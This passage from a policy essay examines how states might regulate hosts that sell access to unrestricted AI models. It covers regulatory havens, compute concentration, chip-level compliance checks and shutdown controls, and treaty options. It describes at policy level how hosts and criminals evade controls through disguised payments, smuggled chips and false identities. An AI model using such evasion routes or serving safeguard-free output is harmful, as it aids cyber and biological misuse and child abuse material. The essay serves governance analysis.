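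If the United States did ban them, enforcement would also affect which hosts remained. PartyGaming, which had shareholders to answer to, left the American market at once, while companies willing to disguise payments stayed for years. Abliteration, which talks to reporters and blocks written descriptions of child sexual abuse, might similarly close or add safeguards, leaving its customers to less careful competitors. Those competitors might advertise limits without enforcing them. Virtualine told customers it did not allow "child contents", but according to American prosecutors, it knowingly hosted a forum that sold sexual images of children and kept it online after police in three countries had complained.

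## Would agreement between states close the gap?

If the United States banned unrestricted hosts, they could look for another country that would accept them. A government might welcome them because a host's taxes and wages stay in the country, while most of the people its customers harm live elsewhere.

Larkfield shows how uneven this can be. On the earlier assumptions, it would pay Uruguay $500,000 a year in tax. Uruguay has about 3.5 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.043 percent. If the harm from Larkfield's model fell evenly on everyone in the world, Uruguay's share would cost less than the tax brings in until the worldwide total reached:

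$500,000 ÷ 0.00043 ≈ $1.2 billion a year

The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so the same tax would stop covering the damage to Americans once worldwide damage reached about $12 million. By this reckoning, large countries have the most reason to restrict hosts, but other motives can outweigh that reason. President Trump, for example, argues that regulation stifles innovation and favours China, according to Bubola and Politi in *Javier Milei promociona a Argentina como un refugio sin reglas*.

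### How companies and governments respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* (2025) describes the problem as a game with repeated rounds. A government first decides whether to regulate what companies do on its territory. If it does, a company can comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity to a laxer country while still hoping to sell in the stricter one. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its law beyond its borders, as the EU did with the AI Act.

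Evasion is easier with digital products because they don't pass through a port where officials can seize them. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where the fair-use doctrine protected it, and Europeans could still use Google Books. Lancieri and colleagues nevertheless think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can retaliate.

A company can improve its chances by sharing its gains with the laxer country. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and the jobs and exports they brought gave Ireland a reason to keep those policies. Other EU countries bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded by offering similar incentives.

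Regulatory competition between countries can end in four ways. Countries may agree on common rules. One large market may set the standard for everyone, as when Apple put USB-C ports on iPhones worldwide after the EU required them in Europe. Countries may insist on incompatible rules, forcing companies to build separate products or leave some markets. Or each country may keep its own rules and tolerate some evasion, which Lancieri and colleagues call "benign fragmentation". Consumer protection already works this way. Americans and Europeans buy many of the same goods with different warranties, and manufacturers lose little by adapting.

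Much of what an unrestricted host sells fits this benign case. If Britain permits a satire that Thailand forbids, neither country has to change its law. Attack code is different, because code that Uruguay permits can harm a German hospital that has no say in Uruguay's law. A treaty could therefore cover only serious cyber and biological misuse and child sexual abuse material, and governments would probably accept a short list more readily than a general code for chatbots.

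Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to act separately on AI, with occasional cooperation among allies. They think a broad agreement would require something like a consensus that AI threatens humanity as nuclear weapons do. In September 2026, after their paper, many leaders at the UN General Assembly agreed to address AI's risks, but Bubola and Politi report that the leaders' strategies still differ.

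Industry is also less likely to push for common rules on hosting than on development. A developer that has to build different models for different countries loses economies of scale. Larkfield could use the same model with a different filter for each country, so it would lose little from differences between national rules and could profit from gaps in them.

The best-known haven might also be a large country. Lancieri and colleagues read President Trump's January 2025 order on AI as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States for lighter rules.

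### Argentina's offer

Argentina has made the most explicit offer of a haven. In June 2026 President Javier Milei promised in the Financial Times to keep AI "unregulated", according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina* (2026). In September he told the UN that Argentina would not regulate AI preventively. He also told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, "We are going to leave it free," as quoted in KSL's *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven*, an Associated Press story from November.

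His government sent Congress two bills in May. One, called Super RIGI, would cut the corporate tax rate from 25 to 15 percent for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries. la diaria's *Milei impulsa una IA sin controles* quotes a clause that would give investors a right to these incentives, comparable to property, that later laws could not take away. The lower house passed the bill by 130 votes to 106 in June, according to Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026), but by early November the Senate had not yet passed it. Larkfield could not use it, because the $1 billion minimum is about 139 times its annual revenue.

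The other bill would create companies that AI agents run and that need no human shareholders. These companies could sign contracts and own property. But according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous kind would need a human legal representative, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation and, where money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer. Milei has said that companies must also disclose their ultimate owners. The historian Yuval Noah Harari still fears a gap in liability. Milei replies that a named legal entity is easier to regulate than software without one. The opposition in Congress had stalled the plan by November.

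Larkfield would gain little by moving from Uruguay to Argentina. The reported plans would not protect a host from prosecution for knowingly helping a hacker, and a promise not to regulate preventively would still let the government punish harm afterwards. Argentina has also belonged since 2018 to the Budapest Convention, a treaty that requires its members to outlaw hacking and help with one another's investigations. To shelter a host from foreign police, Argentina would have to refuse that help, which is a much bigger step than declining to regulate developers.

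The offer hasn't yet produced much computing power either. KSL reports that a Polish company plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia but has no customer for it and doesn't expect to start building until around 2028. Some investors are waiting for next year's presidential election. One senior official said companies also want Argentina to settle its rules on copyright and on sending personal data abroad. Large investors, at least, seem to want predictable laws as well as permissive ones.

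### Data centres under foreign law

Some countries give foreign data a special legal status. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that has protections similar to an embassy's. Under a 2018 Bahraini law, data that a foreign customer stores in a Bahraini data centre can be subject to the law of the customer's own country. A Saudi draft law from April 2025 would allow several similar arrangements, some for governments and some for private customers. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) sets out a framework for such "digital embassies".

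These arrangements replace one country's law with another's, so they would help an unrestricted host only if the foreign law was permissive. Larkfield might argue that Uruguayan law governs its files in Bahrain. Bahraini police might then need a Uruguayan court's cooperation to search them, which could delay an investigation. But Estonia's agreement protects a government's own records, and agreeing to store those does not commit a state to sheltering a public chatbot.

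### How many countries would have to agree?

Few countries have data centres where anyone can rent AI chips. In 2024 Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found that 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, which are clusters of large connected data centres, and that 30 of them had regions with GPUs, the main type of AI chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the same study as finding that China and the United States had 49 of the regions with GPUs and the rest of the world had 52.

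A newer count by Oxford researchers found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could train models, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. That is about 31 percent more regions than in the earlier count, but only three more countries. The comparison is rough because the two counts may not cover the same cloud companies. Deloitte, citing the Oxford research, gives the total as 34 countries and reports that American and Chinese companies manage 90 percent of all AI computing power.

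By these figures, more than 30 governments would have to agree if each controlled only the data centres on its own territory. If governments also controlled their own companies abroad, the United States and China could together impose duties on most compute providers.

Even then, enough chips would remain for many hosts. Suppose the world has ten million advanced chips and companies from other countries manage a tenth of them. Those companies could supply:

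1,000,000 ÷ 16 = 62,500 hosts with sixteen chips each

Most of these chips would be busy with other work, and public cloud counts leave out machines that hosts buy for themselves. So an agreement between the two largest powers could make chips harder to rent, but could not shut down every host. It would do more to control the training of the largest models, which requires many thousands of chips working together.

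### Does restriction push users out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restrictions can backfire. If governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to use AI through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the danger might not fall by much.

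There is good evidence that restrictions on chips cause evasion. American prosecutors described a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. But a company that buys banned chips may need thousands of them for years, whereas a person whose chatbot refuses a request can give up, rephrase the request or use a search engine.

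Gomes's evidence about model users is weaker. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent said they had evidence, or suspected, that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. This suggests that workplace bans are hard to enforce. But these tools include ordinary chatbots, whose developers may well monitor them more closely than any unrestricted host does. He also points to the growth of Hugging Face, which held more than two million public models by 2025, and of software that runs models on home computers. Both grew while downloading was legal, so their growth doesn't show that restrictions drove anyone to use them.

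Gomes claims only that displacement may cancel out what a restriction achieves. A study that followed the same users before and after a restriction would be better evidence, but he does not offer one.

Whether a ban agreed between states reduces misuse depends on how many people move to another host and how well the closed one was supervised. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a host that stops 40 percent of them, so 600 succeed. If a ban closes that host and 500 of the 1,000 move to one that stops nobody, 500 succeed and misuse falls. If 700 move, 700 succeed and misuse rises. Determined criminals are the most likely to move, so the people who give up are probably less dangerous on average.

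Gomes's argument is therefore much stronger against closing supervised services than against closing unrestricted ones. If Abliteration's customers moved abroad, the authorities would lose an address they could send a court order to. They would not lose a history of what those customers had asked, because there would be none if Abliteration keeps no records, as it promises.

### Checks built into chips

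Gomes would rather leave models open and supervise the hardware. One proposal he describes, FlexHEG, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small processor. The processor could confirm that the chip was obeying agreed rules without revealing the owner's data or model.

He suggests starting with three rules. Owners would keep signed records of training runs above a certain size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies, on hardware that prevents duplication. Chips would also have to confirm regularly that they were following the rules, and a chip that missed its check would lose some of its capabilities.

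These rules would hardly affect Larkfield. Sixteen H200s at full speed could retrain its model in about four hours, far below any practical threshold. The rule on registered copies only suits closed models, because a developer can't register every copy of a file that anyone may download. Gomes says his starting rules don't restrict how people deploy models, so a host with new chips could pass every check and keep selling unrestricted answers.

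The technology isn't ready for large models either. Gomes notes that most confidential computing still relies on ordinary processors, and he cites a test in which GPUs were about 12 times as fast on average. Existing AI chips would also keep working for years without full checks. He compares this to the phase-out of ozone-damaging gases, which allowed a long transition. The comparison fits Larkfield less well than it fits a technology that needs a constant supply of new hardware, because Larkfield needs only sixteen old chips. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge and his co-authors warned in 2024 that tracking chips could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips", according to the University of Cambridge.

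Gomes wants an international body to oversee the system, with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would check how much computing power developers had used in training, whether they had completed safety tests, and what limits they had declared on a model's use. It would scrutinize developers more closely if reports were missing or patterns looked suspicious. A developer that kept breaking the rules could lose its certification, and member states could then restrict its access to chips.

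Similar proposals also focus on developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses how governments could be sure that nobody was carrying out a secret or unsafe training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for ways to verify claims about advanced AI that would reduce the risk of an arms race. Inspectors are well suited to that work because a major training run occupies a large data centre for a long time. They are less suited to policing hosts, whose equipment could fit in a couple of server racks.

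### Testing the options

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for governments to regulate together: harm crosses borders, companies can move to escape rules, some governments lack the capacity to regulate alone, and national systems need to work with one another. The first three apply strongly to hosts of unrestricted models. An attack planned in one country can hit a hospital in another, a host can copy its model to new servers in hours, and many governments have nobody who can test what a model will do.

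Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international oversight of compute providers and shared monitoring of incidents. They found lower or mixed benefits from controls on chip distribution. This is plausible because the United States can already impose conditions on chip exports alone, as its remote-access rule of November 2026 shows. Their framework measures what governments would gain by cooperating, but it does not measure whether a host would obey.

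States could agree on common minimum duties, with each participating country requiring hosts of powerful models to filter out serious cyber and biological misuse and to identify customers who need an exemption. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) considers a single global regulator unlikely but recommends that countries recognise one another's core safety standards. A host would then need to prove compliance only once. Participating countries could also require hosts to run their models in participating countries. Ansari found that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already offer to confine processing to particular regions, so large companies could comply easily.

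Countries could instead agree to collect one another's fines, preserve evidence, close accounts on request and extradite suspects. The remaining options are conditions on chip exports and Gomes's hardware checks, both with added rules about hosting.

The table compares how each would affect Abliteration, Larkfield, a criminal host that rents servers under false names, and a host that a government secretly supports.

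| | Abliteration | Larkfield | Criminal host | State-backed host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum duties | Would have to add filters and customer checks | Same, if Uruguay takes part | Would ignore them | Would ignore them |
| Mutual enforcement | Adds little while it stays in California | Makes fines and court orders collectable | Helps police seize servers and arrest owners | Its government would refuse |
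| Conditions on chip exports | Would not cover servers in the United States | Could limit new rentals abroad | Stolen identities and smuggled chips get around them | Weak if the state has its own chips |
| Hardware checks | Could confirm that a filter is running | Same, but only on new chips | Could disable unregistered new chips | Work only if the state accepts them |

Abliteration is the easiest case. Congress could pass a law imposing legal duties on the company without a treaty. An agreement between states would matter afterwards, by leaving the company fewer places to move to.

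Uruguay's cooperation would be the simplest way to control Larkfield, but if Malaysia took part and Uruguay didn't, Malaysia could still order the data centre to close Larkfield's account. It is therefore more important for an agreement to include countries with many compute providers than to include every country where a host might register. Egan and Heim gave similar advice in 2023, when they urged the United States to seek international partners for its customer checks.

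Mutual enforcement would do the most against a criminal host. Such a host will ignore a law requiring filters, but it still needs servers with scarce chips, and police can seize the servers if the country where they are located cooperates.

None of the options would reliably stop a state-backed host. Its government can refuse extradition, pay for the chips and mislead inspectors. Other countries could respond with sanctions or diplomatic pressure, as they do after state-backed cyberattacks, but they would first have to prove that the government backed the service. However, a government with skilled hackers has little need to sell its tools to the public, and selling them would also help its enemies.

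The options also differ in how soon they could work. Governments could adopt minimum duties through ordinary legislation, and police already exchange evidence under treaties. Hardware checks would depend on new chips replacing most of the old ones. Countries that wanted results before 2030 would have to begin with hosts and compute providers.

### Sovereignty, speech and unequal access

A small country may object that powerful countries would write the rules and then punish it for disagreeing. The Financial Action Task Force's blacklists show that this can happen. Hardware controls could make the imbalance worse, because whoever controlled the checks might be able to switch off another country's computers. Gomes cites a warning that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch.

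He proposes that regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, verify compliance in their own regions, and that no single country or company be able to order a shutdown. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe how shared control over shutdowns could work. A chip would obey certain instructions only after several parties had signed them cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person's authorisation. This would protect Uruguay from an arbitrary American order, but it would also let a few governments block a justified one.

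Common duties for hosts raise fewer problems of this kind, because each country would enforce them under its own law. Uruguay would still give up some freedom to decide what its companies may sell. A supporter could reply that it would give up this freedom only for services that can seriously injure people abroad, who have no vote in Uruguay.

The threat to free expression is a more serious objection. A worldwide agreement would include governments that jail their critics, and they would want "harmful output" to cover protest flyers and jokes about their rulers. They could also use mutual enforcement to demand the names of dissidents who had used a foreign host. Gomes accepts that governments could use hardware controls for censorship. He wants public logs of every enforcement action, rules that expire unless governments renew them, and seats for civil society groups on the oversight body.

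Those safeguards would help most where courts and journalists are free to use them. A narrow treaty would protect people better. It could list the few kinds of misuse it covers, explicitly exclude political speech, and let a country refuse any request about conduct that is legal at home, as countries usually can with extradition. The right to refuse would slow some investigations and give permissive countries a way to protect their hosts, but without it a government could use the treaty against a dissident who had written to a Californian service.

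Gomes cares most about the objection that access to computing power is unequal. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China about 15 percent, according to Epoch AI figures he cites. Most other countries can't train a leading model, so open weights give them one of their few chances to run and adapt AI without depending on a foreign company. If governments restricted downloads, hospitals and other users in those countries would lose more than their counterparts in the United States.

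Falling prices partly address this objection. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the cost of running a model about as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold. But Gomes points out that cheap access through a foreign service still leaves a country dependent on that service and sends its citizens' data abroad.

Minimum duties could apply only to businesses that sell access to powerful models, so that hospitals, universities and ministries could still download and run a model themselves. Small hosts in poorer countries would need free filters and cheap certification, because otherwise only large foreign companies could afford to comply. Gomes also proposes that development banks pay for public projects on supervised chips, in areas such as health and farming. This would give countries a reason to join besides the threat of a blacklist, but someone would have to provide the money.
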